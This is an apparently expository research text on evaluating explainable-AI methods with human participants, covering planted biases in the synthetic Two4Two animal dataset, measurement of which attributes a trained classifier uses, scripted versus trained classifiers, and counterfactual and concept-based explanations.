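A planted bias can be so obvious that participants find it without help. This shows up in a pilot if nearly everyone names the biased attribute after seeing only ordinary images and the model's answers. Sixt and colleagues checked this in a separate study with 50 people before comparing any explanations, and only about half of those whose answers they kept recognised that colour mattered. If a bias is too visible, the researcher can let the two classes' distributions overlap more or restrict the bias to fewer images, but either change requires retraining the network.

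Weakening a bias increases the risk that the network will not learn it. Schüßler notes that a biased dataset does not guarantee a biased model. Sixt and colleagues point out that what a network learns also depends on its architecture, training procedure and random starting values, so two networks trained on the same images may differ. If the network has not learned the bias, changing only the biased attribute in a set of pictures will barely move the logit. A researcher who does not check for this will list the attribute as relevant in her answer key and mark participants wrong for correctly saying that the model ignores it. Widening the ambiguous band or strengthening the correlation may help the network learn the bias.

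The images may also contain an unintended clue to the class. For instance, an animal with both pairs of legs stretched out is longer than a Peeky, so if the program places animals too close to the edge, the frame might cut off more Stretchies. Mistakes in the sampler can have similar effects. Comparing the saved values for the two classes will reveal an accidental correlation between attributes, but not a clue that arises during rendering. To detect such a clue, the researcher can train a network on the version without planted biases. If its accuracy is clearly above the ceiling for legs alone, something else in the pictures must indicate the class. The researcher can also change the supposedly irrelevant attributes one at a time. In the 2022 model, such changes sometimes moved the logit, but not in a consistent direction, as one would expect if these attributes carried no information about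 the class.

Finally, some participants may not be able to see the bias. The 2022 study's preregistration, a public plan filed before data collection, excluded people with very small screens but did not include a colour vision test. Using red and blue probably reduced this problem, since people with the common forms of colour blindness usually find them easier to tell apart than red and green. But pale shades in the middle of the range are harder to distinguish, and online participants' screens also differ. Participants who cannot see the colours will tend to miss the colour bias under every explanation while doing normally on legs and shape, and the researcher may blame the explanations. Asking participants to sort a few animals by colour during the tutorial would identify these people before the study begins.

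## Measuring which attributes the trained model uses

A network may not learn a planted bias, so the researcher cannot treat her list of planted correlations as the ground truth for testing explanations. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises the same objection to several earlier synthetic datasets. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a network could ignore a watermark that matched the label perfectly if something else in the image predicted the label well enough. The paper's remedy, illustrated with watermarked X-rays, is to reassign labels so that the medical features predict them less well and a network must use the watermark to classify the images accurately. The ambiguous animals in Two4Two create a similar but much weaker incentive, because they make up only about 8% of the images.

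Networks also rely on some features more than others that predict the label equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple figures in which colour, shape and other properties were each enough to identify the class. They then tested the networks on combinations missing from the training images to find out which property each had learned. For example, if small figures had belonged to one class, blue figures to another and triangles to a third, the class a network assigned to a small blue triangle would show which property it used. All three types of network they tried relied mainly on colour, and ten runs with different starting weights gave similar results.

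This suggests that starting weights matter little when one feature is much easier to learn than the rest. They may matter more for Two4Two, where the biases are weaker, but Sixt and colleagues published measurements for only one trained network.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, relied too heavily on the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the class more reliably. In Two4Two, the animal's colour covers all eight blocks, while the legs' position affects only where two of them are placed. A network might therefore use colour more than its predictivity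 justifies.

In their 2021 study, Schuessler and colleagues based the answer key on the biases they had planted in colour and rotation, and did not report measuring how much the model used either attribute. The 2022 study added this measurement.

### Comparing pairs of images

The researcher takes the saved values for one image, draws a new value for one attribute, such as the colour, and renders a second image with the other nine unchanged. She runs the model on both images and records how much the logit changed. Because only the colour differs, it must have caused the change. She repeats this for many images and every attribute to get the attribute ground truth, a measured record of which attributes the trained model uses.

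For pair i, let Δaᵢ be the change in the attribute and Δfᵢ the resulting change in the logit. Sixt and colleagues summarised the n pairs for each attribute with three measures:

share of flips = (pairs whose two logits have opposite signs) / n

median absolute logit change = median of |Δf₁|, |Δf₂|, …, |Δfₙ|

R² = 1 − Σ(Δfᵢ − Pᵢ)² / Σ(Δfᵢ − M)²

In the last formula, M is the average logit change, and Pᵢ is the change that a straight line fitted to all the pairs predicts from Δaᵢ. R² is 1 if the line predicts every change exactly, and 0 if knowing how the attribute changed doesn't help predict the logit change.

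Flips are the easiest of the three to understand, but they depend on how close the images are to the class boundary. An image with a logit of 0.1 may flip after a tiny change, while one with a logit of 6 can keep its class after a large one. The median does not have this problem, but it does not measure the direction of the changes. R² captures direction but not size. If every step towards blue raised the logit by the same tiny amount, R² would be 1 even though colour hardly affected the output.

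A straight line is also unsuitable for a circular attribute such as yaw. Yaw angles of 1° and 359° look nearly the same but differ by 358° in the calculation. If the logit followed the cosine of the yaw over a full turn, R² would be about zero even though the model was using yaw systematically. A researcher who plants a yaw bias should therefore limit the range of angles or fit a curve that repeats every 360°.

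### An example with four pairs

The following invented numbers show why counting flips is not enough. Each row starts with one image. The researcher makes two copies and changes the colour in one and the bending in the other, by the same amount on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive logit means the model predicts Peeky.

| Image | Logit before | Change in the attribute | Logit after changing colour | Logit after changing bending |
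|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +2.1 | −0.5 (flip) |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 (flip) | +1.1 (flip) |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −3.1 |
| 4 | +1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 (flip) | +2.0 |

Changing either attribute flips two of the four predictions and gives a median absolute logit change of 1.3. But raising the colour value always raises the logit and lowering it always lowers the logit, so a straight line fits the changes almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). For bending, one increase lowers the logit and the other raises it, and the two decreases also have opposite effects, so a straight line explains almost none of the variation (R² = 0.01). Bending affects the model's output, but more bending doesn't consistently favour either class.

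### Results for the 2022 model

The table gives the measurements Sixt and colleagues published, along with the answer they counted as correct. They asked one question about rotation and bending together, and none about the animal's position in the frame.

| Attribute | Flips (%) | Median absolute logit change | R² | Angle to classifier weights | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.68 | 2.493 | 0.933 | 79.9° | Relevant |
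| Animal colour | 7.08 | 0.886 | 0.751 | 85.3° | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.92 | 0.577 | 0.307 | 88.5° | Relevant |
| Position Y | 2.96 | 0.597 | 0.007 | 89.7° | Not asked |
| Background colour | 2.64 | 0.523 | 0.006 | 89.7° | Irrelevant |
| Yaw | 3.48 | 0.669 | 0.001 | 89.8° | Irrelevant |
| Roll | 2.26 | 0.413 | 0.001 | 89.9° | Irrelevant |
| Bending | 3.64 | 0.605 | 0.000 | 89.8° | Irrelevant |
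| Pitch | 3.50 | 0.627 | 0.000 | 90.0° | Irrelevant |
| Position X | 3.38 | 0.581 | 0.000 | 89.9° | Not asked |

The legs' position clearly matters most. Replacing it with a random one flips 41.68% of the model's predictions, which is close to the expected maximum. Even a model that used only the legs would flip about 50% of its predictions, because the new position leaves the animal in the same class about half the time.

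Colour comes second on every measure. Sixt and colleagues expected the model to rely more on colour than on shape, because colour adds information about the class. Experiments by Scimeca and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that colour may be easier for networks to learn. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could train a second network on data with the biases swapped, so that shape added information and colour did not.

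Changing any one of the seven attributes unrelated to the class still flips between 2.3% and 3.6% of predictions, which surprised the researchers. This is probably because turning or moving an animal alters many pixels and shifts the logit a little, which is enough to flip the prediction for an image near the decision boundary. The near-zero R² values show that these shifts have no consistent linear direction. Roll has the least effect, but its typical changes are also the smallest. All the measures depend on how widely an attribute varies, so the figure for roll does not show how the model would respond to an animal tipped by 40°.

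### Angles between feature changes and classifier weights

The angles in the table come from inside the network. The 2022 model is an invertible network, which means that its internal features contain enough information to reconstruct the image. It converts an image into a long list of numbers, the feature vector z, and calculates the logit as a weighted sum:

f = w·z + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If changing an attribute changes the features by Δz, then

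Δf = w·Δz = |w| × |Δz| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the feature change and the weights. At 90° the cosine is zero, so the features change but the logit does not. In a space with very many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so the legs' average of 79.9° is a substantial departure.

The angles explain how an attribute can change the features a lot without changing the answer. Changing the pitch moved the feature vector by 69.5 on average, compared with 53.8 for colour. The features therefore encode the animal's pitch, but pitch has little effect on the weighted sum. A researcher who looked only at how much the features changed would rank pitch above colour.

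Multiplying the average feature change by the cosine of the average angle roughly estimates each attribute's consistent effect on the logit. By this estimate, the legs' effect is 2.8 times that of colour, which matches the ratio of their median logit changes. Shape's effect is about 40% of colour's and roughly seven times bending's, although its median logit change is slightly smaller than bending's. The median also includes shifts with no consistent direction, which probably account for most of the changes caused by bending. Anyone repeating the calculation should order every pair from the lower to the higher attribute value, because otherwise inward and outward leg movements would cancel out and their angles would average about 90°.

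### Should block shape count as relevant?

Sixt and colleagues preregistered legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture (rotation and bending) as irrelevant. Because they fixed this answer key before collecting data, they could not adjust it to suit the participants' answers. But the measurements separate relevant from irrelevant attributes less clearly than the key does.

Shape flipped 3.92% of predictions and bending 3.64%. All the published percentages are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 5,000 pairs per attribute. If so, shape caused 196 flips and bending 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By median logit change, shape ranks eighth of the ten attributes, behind yaw, pitch and bending. A participant who had seen only these two measures would have good reason to call posture at least as relevant as shape, but that answer would be wrong according to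 the answer key.

Counting shape as relevant, as the key does, is defensible because shape affects the model's output in a consistent direction. Its R² of 0.307 is more than 40 times the highest value for any unbiased attribute. If someone gave the model a batch of Peekies with round blocks, its errors would tend towards Stretchy, whereas unusual postures would produce errors in both directions. People who look for biases usually want to find systematic errors like those caused by the round blocks.

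The question's wording is harder to defend. Participants answered "How relevant is the rotation and bending of the animal for the system?" by choosing "relevant" or "irrelevant". The question doesn't restrict relevance to consistent effects, and Schüßler himself writes in his dissertation that every pixel or feature is marginally relevant to the model. The question also combines four attributes that the researchers had measured separately, and changing all four at once would probably flip more predictions than changing any one.

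Because each participant answered only five questions, reversing the answer key for shape would raise or lower every individual score by 20 percentage points. Researchers can report the results with and without a borderline attribute to show how much their conclusions depend on it.

### Where to draw the line

A test of statistical significance would classify even the background as relevant, because with 5,000 pairs its R² of 0.006 is far above what chance would produce. The researcher instead needs a threshold based on effect size, and the unbiased attributes provide a natural comparison. In the 2022 model, the highest R² among them is 0.007 and the next value is 0.307, so any threshold between the two gives the same key. If a planted attribute had an R² of 0.03, it would be better to train another network or leave the attribute out of the scoring than to argue over a cut-off. The researcher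 should make this decision before any participant sees the images.

Another solution is to replace the yes-or-no answer key. Sixt and colleagues list the binary choice among their study's limitations, though mainly because it restricted what they could learn about participants' difficulties. If participants rated or ranked the attributes, the researcher could compare their order with the measured one, and a participant who placed shape just above posture would be penalized only slightly. The researcher would still have to choose which measure to use for the order, since shape ranks third by R² and eighth by median logit change.

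Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on an attribute minus an ideal classifier's reliance on it. In Two4Two, an ideal classifier would use colour for the ambiguous animals and would never need shape, so some of the model's reliance on colour is justified, but none of its consistent reliance on shape is. Both attributes count for bias discovery, because participants have to say what the model uses, not whether it should use it.

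### Effects that averages hide

An attribute may matter a great deal for a few images and not at all for the rest. If it flips 40% of the predictions in 5% of the images and none elsewhere, the overall share of flipped predictions is 2%, lower than the background's, and the median logit change could be close to zero. A colour bias that holds only for animals turned beyond a certain angle could therefore go unnoticed.

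The colour bias in the 2022 dataset is strongest for the ambiguous animals, but the published figures suggest that the model also uses colour for some animals whose legs are clearly on one side, perhaps because it slightly misjudges the legs' position. If colour alone decided the ambiguous cases, and new colours favoured each class equally often, redrawing the colour would flip the model's prediction for about half of them, or 3.9% of all images. The measured share was 7.08%. Some of the remaining flips may be random, but randomness probably can't account for all of them, because the shares for the unbiased attributes also include flips among ambiguous animals.

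Calculating the measures separately for different ranges of the legs' position would answer the question. The same method works if each range has enough pairs. Of 5,000 pairs drawn at random, fewer than 400 would start with an ambiguous animal, so it makes sense to render more pairs of that kind.

Changing one attribute at a time can also miss attributes that substitute for each other, as with the beak and tail in FunnyBirds. Varying two attributes together solves this problem. Hermann and colleagues use a 30-by-30 grid of values for two features and record the model's decision for all 900 combinations. The same grid for colour and legs in Two4Two would show at which leg positions a change of colour reverses the model's decision.

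### Combinations that are rare in training

Most clear Peekies in the training images have cubic blocks. Redrawing the shape without regard to the legs produces many Peekies with round blocks, which were rare in training. The network's responses to them may be erratic and may reveal little about how it handles ordinary images.

Yet unusual combinations are often the only way to separate two attributes. In the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, a network that used colour and one that used shape would have given identical answers for every training image, and only the combinations missing from the training set distinguished them. Participants face the same difficulty. In the baseline condition of the 2022 study, they saw 50 images from the validation set, few of which would have combined clearly inward legs with round blocks. The answer key can therefore list an attribute as used by the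 model when the participants' images contain little evidence of its use.

This problem does not arise for legs' positions between 0.45 and 0.55, where shape is unbiased, so redrawing it does not create rare combinations. If rounder blocks still consistently shifted the logit towards Stretchy in this range, the network would be applying a correlation learned from less ambiguous animals. The researcher could then count shape as relevant without relying on images unlike those in training.

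## Using a scripted classifier instead of a trained one

A researcher who trains a network has to measure which attributes it uses, and the results for some attributes can be borderline, as they were for block shape in the 2022 model. A scripted classifier avoids this problem because it involves no model. The experimenter writes the answers and explanations herself and presents them to participants as the output of an AI.

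For rendered images, the script can be a formula. Suppose the pretend AI should sort Two4Two animals by their legs and, in doubtful cases, by their colour. On the scales of the 2022 dataset, low leg values mean Peeky, and colour runs from 0 (red) to 1 (blue). The researcher could write:

score = 10 × (0.5 − legs) + 2 × (colour − 0.5)

A positive score means Peeky. For a reddish animal with legs at 0.48 and colour at 0.2, the legs contribute 0.2 and the colour contributes −0.6, so the score is −0.4 and the classifier labels it a Stretchy. If the researcher raises the colour to 0.8, the score rises to +0.8 and the label changes to Peeky. Colour can shift the score by at most 1 in either direction, so it can change the label only when the legs are between 0.4 and 0.6. Block shape, bending and background have no effect, unlike in the trained model.

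The formula also lets researchers control the explanations. They can render a perfect counterfactual by changing only the colour until the score crosses zero, or a flawed one by also changing the background. With a trained network, they have to accept whatever the explanation method produces.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to test how much accuracy an explanation can lose before people stop learning from it. Instead of pictures, they used line graphs, each showing a randomly wandering line of 200 points with a peak or a valley added over 30 points at a random place. The pretend AI answered "Class A" for an added peak and "Class B" for an added valley. The line also formed similar peaks and valleys by chance, so people could not easily tell which one mattered. A heatmap over the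 graph, much like a saliency map, highlighted the region that had supposedly decided the answer.

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and divided them into four groups. One group saw a heatmap centred on the right region. For the other three, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that region, but kept its colours and smoothness the same. Participants made 20 forward predictions with feedback on the AI's actual answer, then 20 without feedback. Only the second 20 counted towards the score, and guessing would give 50%.

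| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | Participants who later named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% than at either higher level, and hardly fell further at 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%. But the group at 70% was already close to guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The small drop from 70% to 55% therefore doesn't show that further errors in an explanation are harmless.

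Participants also varied widely. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right. Yet 37% of the group with the worst heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with the best.

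Each group's heatmaps were the same quality in both phases, so the study can't show whether poor heatmaps kept people from learning the rule or from applying it to new graphs. Switching half of each group to perfect heatmaps for the last 20 graphs would separate these two effects. Baer and colleagues also point out that every group had some explanation, so they cannot say whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

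The study used graphs because people can often interpret pictures without an explanation. This makes the experiment cleaner but limits how far its results apply to images. The finding that a correct location is often not enough probably does apply to saliency maps of images. Even with a perfect heatmap, participants still had to work out that the direction of the bump mattered.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. If a highlight slips partly off an animal's leg, viewers can still tell it is probably meant for the leg. A small shift may make no difference for an attribute like colour, which covers the whole animal. But if the highlight moves from the legs to the end of the spine, people may name the wrong part. Finding the threshold for images would require repeating the experiment with them.

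### Concept-based explanations put together by hand

Scripting also lets researchers vary several properties of an explanation independently. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, did this with a pretend AI that judged whether photographs of people near railway tracks showed a dangerous situation. Each answer came with five snippets from other photographs, which supposedly showed what the AI had detected. Müller selected the snippets by hand from five collections of railway images. Each of the 33 participants completed 60 trials, one for each combination of six kinds of scene, five kinds of explanation and two possible answers. They rated how well the AI had performed on a scale from 0 to 100.

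Ratings averaged 62.8 when the people in the snippets had the same position relative to the tracks and were doing the same thing as the person in the photograph. They fell to 39.9 when the position varied and to 31.9 when the snippets shared only a superficial feature such as clothing. Snippets with the right position but various actions scored only 54.8, about the same as snippets that all showed the same wrong action (56.6). Müller had expected participants to accept the snippets with various actions because these suggest that the AI has a general idea of danger.

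An action may matter for safety, so participants could have had good reason to want it to match. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) therefore added a clearly irrelevant feature, the background. It used photographs of trespassers, presumably posed, taken at a railway testing facility. Each photograph appeared with five others that the AI supposedly treated as similar. The background and the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action each matched in either all five or only two or three. If an AI ignores the background, the images it treats as similar should have different backgrounds, so the same background in all five suggests that the AI relies on it.

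The 59 participants preferred explanations that preserved the relevant features. Ratings were 11.6 points higher when the distance always matched, 8.2 points higher when the direction did and 6.2 points higher when the action did. A constant background made a difference of only 1.4 points, which was not significant. Forty participants rated constant and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, and 14 preferred a constant background. Only 5 preferred variety, even though the instructions had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

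In some combinations, participants gave higher ratings when the background stayed the same, especially if the distance varied. Müller and Klausing conclude that people may reward an AI for relying on the wrong feature. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the general indifference. An analysis with five factors tests 31 main effects and interactions, and one or two of these should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The three interactions that support this conclusion had p-values of 0.014, 0.039 and 0.046.

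The ratings also can't show whether people noticed the repeated background. Someone who overlooked it and someone who saw it but didn't mind would give the same score. Müller and Klausing also suggest that participants may have judged whether the features in the pictures matter for danger, rather than which features the AI had used. Asking participants which features the AI relied on would help distinguish these explanations.

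That question would have made little sense in this experiment, however, because each of the 64 sets of images appeared once with the answer "dangerous" and once with "not dangerous". This balance separates the effect of the explanation from that of the answer, but no consistent rule based on the images could produce such answers, so participants could not have worked out how the AI decides. To test bias discovery or forward prediction, the researcher has to script a rule, as Baer and colleagues did, and give up some of this balance.

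Using photographs also restricted the design. The people and their clothing still differed between images, and walking was the only action held constant. A program that renders the scenes could keep the person and clothing fixed and repeat the test with other actions.

### Real outputs chosen or written to order

Some researchers combine the two approaches by choosing which of a real model's outputs participants see. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) used a network that identifies birds in photographs. Its answers came with either a generated sentence about the bird's appearance or the three most similar training images. The researchers sorted these outputs by hand into four groups, according to whether the answer and the explanation were each right or wrong. Each of the 136 participants identified 12 birds, three from each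 group, first alone and then with the AI's advice.

When people first chose the wrong species and the AI was right, a correct explanation made them more likely to accept its advice, especially if they were not bird experts. But the regression results indicate that when the AI was wrong, people gave up a correct first answer more often if the explanation's images matched the species it had named, although Morrison and colleagues describe this effect in the opposite direction in one sentence.

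This method preserves the kinds of mistakes a real system makes but changes how often they occur. The network correctly identified 86% of the test images from the bird families in the study, but participants saw it succeed only half the time. Experts working with the AI did slightly better than 50%. Morrison and colleagues count this as people and AI doing better together than either does alone, though the experts might not have beaten the AI at its usual accuracy.

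In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations as the researchers instructed. The 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's advice was always right, but one group read explanations that described features of the wrong style. The researchers checked that these explanations mentioned things visible in the picture, so that participants could not reject them immediately. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help and described the styles in their own words.

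| Group (40 people each) | Correct during the task | Correct afterwards, without AI | Score for the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that wrong explanations impair people's skills even after the AI is gone. Participants given wrong explanations did significantly worse during the task than those given right ones. In the test without AI, they scored nine percentage points lower, or about half a building per person, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The group given wrong explanations still scored 12 points higher than people who had never had an AI. They described the styles significantly worse than the advice-only group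 did, but not significantly worse than the group given right explanations.

In both studies, an explanation counted as right if it fitted the species or style the AI had named. Neither study tested whether the AI had used those features. If an AI recognises a bird by the reeds behind it, an explanation that cites the bird's yellow belly may be true of the species but false about the AI. Baer and colleagues defined correctness by what decided the AI's answer, but their AI never made a mistake, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task. They suggest varying the two separately in future. The formula for Two4Two would allow this, because the AI sometimes answers by colour when the legs indicate the other class. A counterfactual that changes only the colour would then correctly explain a wrong answer.

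### When to script and when to train

A scripted classifier is the better choice for questions about people, such as whether they understand a type of explanation or how many errors in it they can tolerate. It also saves the time needed to train a network and check what it has learned. But it provides no evidence about what a real explanation method would produce. Baer and colleagues shifted their heatmaps neatly to one side, but a real saliency map may be patchy or repeatedly highlight the wrong part. Müller chose snippets with a recognisable theme, and an algorithm may fail to find such snippets.

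Scripted explanations are often clearer than real ones, so their failure is more informative than their success. Müller and Klausing note that a real AI's reliance on the background might appear only as a tendency to select rural scenes or sunny weather. People who aren't troubled by seeing the same background five times in a row are unlikely to object to such a subtle pattern. If they had objected to the repeated background, this would only have shown that such explanations can work under favourable conditions.

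To claim that a method helps people understand a model, researchers have to train a network, measure which attributes it uses and show participants the method's actual output. A scripted study with the same images is a useful first step. If most participants can't name the relevant attributes even with perfect explanations, researchers can revise the instructions or the format before training a network. If most participants succeed, researchers can gradually make the explanations less accurate to find out how accurate real ones need to be.

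If participants do well with the scripted explanations but poorly with the real ones, the cause may be the explanation method. It may also be the trained network, which is harder to understand than the script because it reacts slightly to almost every change in the image. To help separate the two causes, the researcher can show another group the trained network's answers with counterfactuals she has rendered by changing one attribute at a time. If this group does well, the explanation method is the more likely problem.

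The researcher can also start with the trained network and then script its typical errors. If a method's counterfactuals often change the background along with the colour, she can render sets in which this happens in none, a quarter or half of the images. Comparing groups that see different sets would show how much this error misleads people.

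## Preparing the explanations and the comparison condition

To test a real explanation method, a researcher has to turn its output into something participants can look at. She also has to decide what the comparison group sees. If participants answer 80% of the questions correctly with an explanation, she can't tell from that score alone how many they would have got right without it. Schuessler and colleagues noticed that many studies with people had no such comparison and showed only that a method could work.

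A comparison group that sees nothing is too easy to beat. Its members can only guess, so people shown almost any display that includes the model's answers would do better, whether or not the explanations are good. The condition is also unrealistic, since people who want to understand a model can usually at least run some images through it and look at the results.

Explanations may also raise scores just by giving people more to look at and making them pay closer attention. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility in online experiments with 1,150 people. One group saw images with the model's predictions, and other groups also saw saliency maps. A control group saw maps computed from the image without using the model. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for new images.

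The control group's accuracy was 0.95 times that of the group without maps for huskies and wolves, 1.02 times for leaves and 0.94 times for two kinds of fox. Extra pictures therefore did little to raise accuracy by themselves. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are small and the control group did slightly better on leaves.

A Two4Two study could include a similar control by shuffling the highlighted regions between images. Sixt and colleagues instead gave their comparison group the same number of images as the other groups.

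### The baseline grid

The baseline is a grid of ordinary images with ten rows and five columns, sorted into columns by the model's logit. The outer columns hold images that the model is "very certain" show a Peeky at one end and a Stretchy at the other, and the middle column is labelled "unsure". Participants look for what the images in a column have in common and how the columns differ. For example, someone who suspects that colour matters can compare the two outer columns.

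Schuessler and colleagues cite evidence that example images are a demanding comparison. In work by Borowski and colleagues, example images helped people understand a network's internal activations better than artificial visualisations did. Schuessler and colleagues' first grid had 30 rows, and the 2022 study cut this to ten.

With ten images per column, a weak bias is easy to miss. Suppose 60% of the animals the model places in a column are reddish. A random sample of ten will contain more reddish than bluish animals only 63% of the time, and more bluish than reddish ones 17% of the time. Showing more images would make the bias clearer, but participants might not look at them all.

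The middle column can also be confusing. Each column covers 20% of the logit values. If this means a fifth of the images, and only about 8% of the images are ambiguous, the "unsure" column must contain many animals whose legs clearly show their class. Such animals puzzled some participants. A narrower middle column would avoid this, but it would include fewer of the images in which colour affects the answer.

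All three conditions in the 2022 study showed 50 images, to keep the amount of visual information equal. This made the viewing effort similar, but the information still differed. The baseline grid showed 50 different animals, which gave people more variety, while the counterfactual display showed ten animals in five versions each, which let people compare versions of the same animal directly.

### Counterfactuals from an invertible network

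The 2022 model is an invertible network, so a program can undo each of its steps and turn features back into an image. In a typical step, the network splits its numbers into two halves, u and v. It leaves u alone and uses it to calculate how to scale and shift v:

v′ = s(u) × v + t(u)

Because u stays the same, the program can calculate s(u) and t(u) again and recover v:

v = (v′ − t(u)) / s(u)

Sixt and colleagues trained their network both to classify the animals and to match the distribution of the training images. Matching the distribution helps the network produce realistic images when it runs backwards from altered features.

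To make a counterfactual from an image x, the program first calculates the feature vector z = φ(x) and the logit f(x) = w·z + b.

It then adds a multiple α of the weights w to the features. The new logit is

w·(z + αw) + b = f(x) + α(w·w)

The step therefore changes the logit by exactly α(w·w). To reach a target logit T, the program sets

α = (T − f(x)) / (w·w)

Finally, it runs the network backwards to get the new picture:

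x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Moving along w gives the shortest step in feature space that produces a given change in the logit.

An invented example uses three features instead of thousands, with z = (1, 2, −1), w = (2, 1, 0) and b = −1. Then w·w is 5 and the logit is 2 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 3, so the model predicts "Peeky". The researcher wants five versions with logits from 4 to −4 to fill one row of the display.

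| Target logit | α | New features | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | (1.4, 2.2, −1) | Peeky |
| 2 | −0.2 | (0.6, 1.8, −1) | Peeky |
| 0 | −0.6 | (−0.2, 1.4, −1) | Undecided |
| −2 | −1.0 | (−1, 1, −1) | Stretchy |
| −4 | −1.4 | (−1.8, 0.6, −1) | Stretchy |

Running the network backwards from each set of features would give five pictures of one animal gradually turning from a Peeky into a Stretchy. Each of the ten rows in the study was such a series, with the same columns as the baseline grid. The starting image did not appear.

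The third feature never changes because its weight is zero. But a single feature does not usually correspond to a single attribute, and an attribute the model ignores can still change. Suppose that moving the legs by one unit changes the features by (1, 0, 0), and that changing the background by one unit changes them by (1, −2, 0). The background has no effect on the logit, since 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Yet a full step along w equals 2.5 units of legs minus half a unit of background:

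(2, 1, 0) = 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) − 0.5 × (1, −2, 0)

The counterfactual would therefore show a different background even though the background does not affect the model's output. The formula guarantees the new logit but not that only relevant attributes change.

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) use a similar method in *ECINN* but choose a different direction. They average the features of all the images the model assigns to each class and move along the difference between the two averages, expecting irrelevant properties such as the background to cancel out. They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits in which only the position of a white dot in the corner indicated the class. The counterfactuals moved the dot and left the digit unchanged. This is an easier test than Two4Two, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

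Hvilshøj and colleagues also recommend showing two versions of each counterfactual. One lies exactly on the boundary between the classes. It shows the smallest change that makes the model undecided, but it may look like a mixture of the two classes. The other lies well inside the new class and shows the difference clearly, but may exaggerate it. A row in the Two4Two display contains both kinds.

Many other methods use a separate image generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that this can make it hard to tell whether a change in the picture reflects the classifier, what the generator has learned about realistic images, or a flaw in the search. An invertible network avoids a second model, but the method cannot explain an ordinary network that is already trained. Accuracy may also be slightly lower. On face photographs, Hvilshøj and colleagues'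 invertible networks had somewhat higher error rates than an ordinary network for three labels and a lower rate for the fourth.

### The concept condition

Sixt and colleagues adapted their concept-based explanations from Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. A layer of an image network calculates a list of numbers for each location in the picture. The method collects these lists from many images in a large table V and approximates it by multiplying two smaller tables:

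V ≈ S × P

Each row of P is a pattern of activations that serves as a concept, and S records how strongly each concept occurs at each location. To display a concept, Zhang and colleagues choose images in which it is strong and highlight the areas where its strength is above the midpoint of its range.

The adapted version drops a restriction from the original, which may matter. Zhang and colleagues allow no negative numbers in S or P, so concepts can only add to each other. In their tests with people, this gave more understandable concepts than two alternatives. Sixt and colleagues used matrix factorisation without the restriction because the invertible network's activations include negative numbers, so their concepts can partly cancel each other out.

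Zhang and colleagues also prefer the last layer before the final averaging and weighted sum, where they can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score. Sixt and colleagues chose layer 342 of 641, which divides the picture into an 8 by 8 grid, and considered it a good compromise between spatial detail and high-level information. But concepts from that layer pass through 299 more layers before they affect the logit, so no fixed weight describes their importance.

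Sixt and colleagues calculated ten components and kept the five whose strength correlated most with the logit. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, which, when squared, means that each component accounts for only 4% to 12% of the variation in the logit. Together, the five would account for between 29% and 51% if they were uncorrelated with each other. A correlation also does not prove that the model uses a component, because the component may merely occur together with something the model does use.

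The display again had ten rows of five images, with two consecutive rows for each concept and the matching regions highlighted. Sixt and colleagues decided against using the labels "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy" from the other conditions because the correlations were so weak that some Stretchies would have appeared under "more Peeky".

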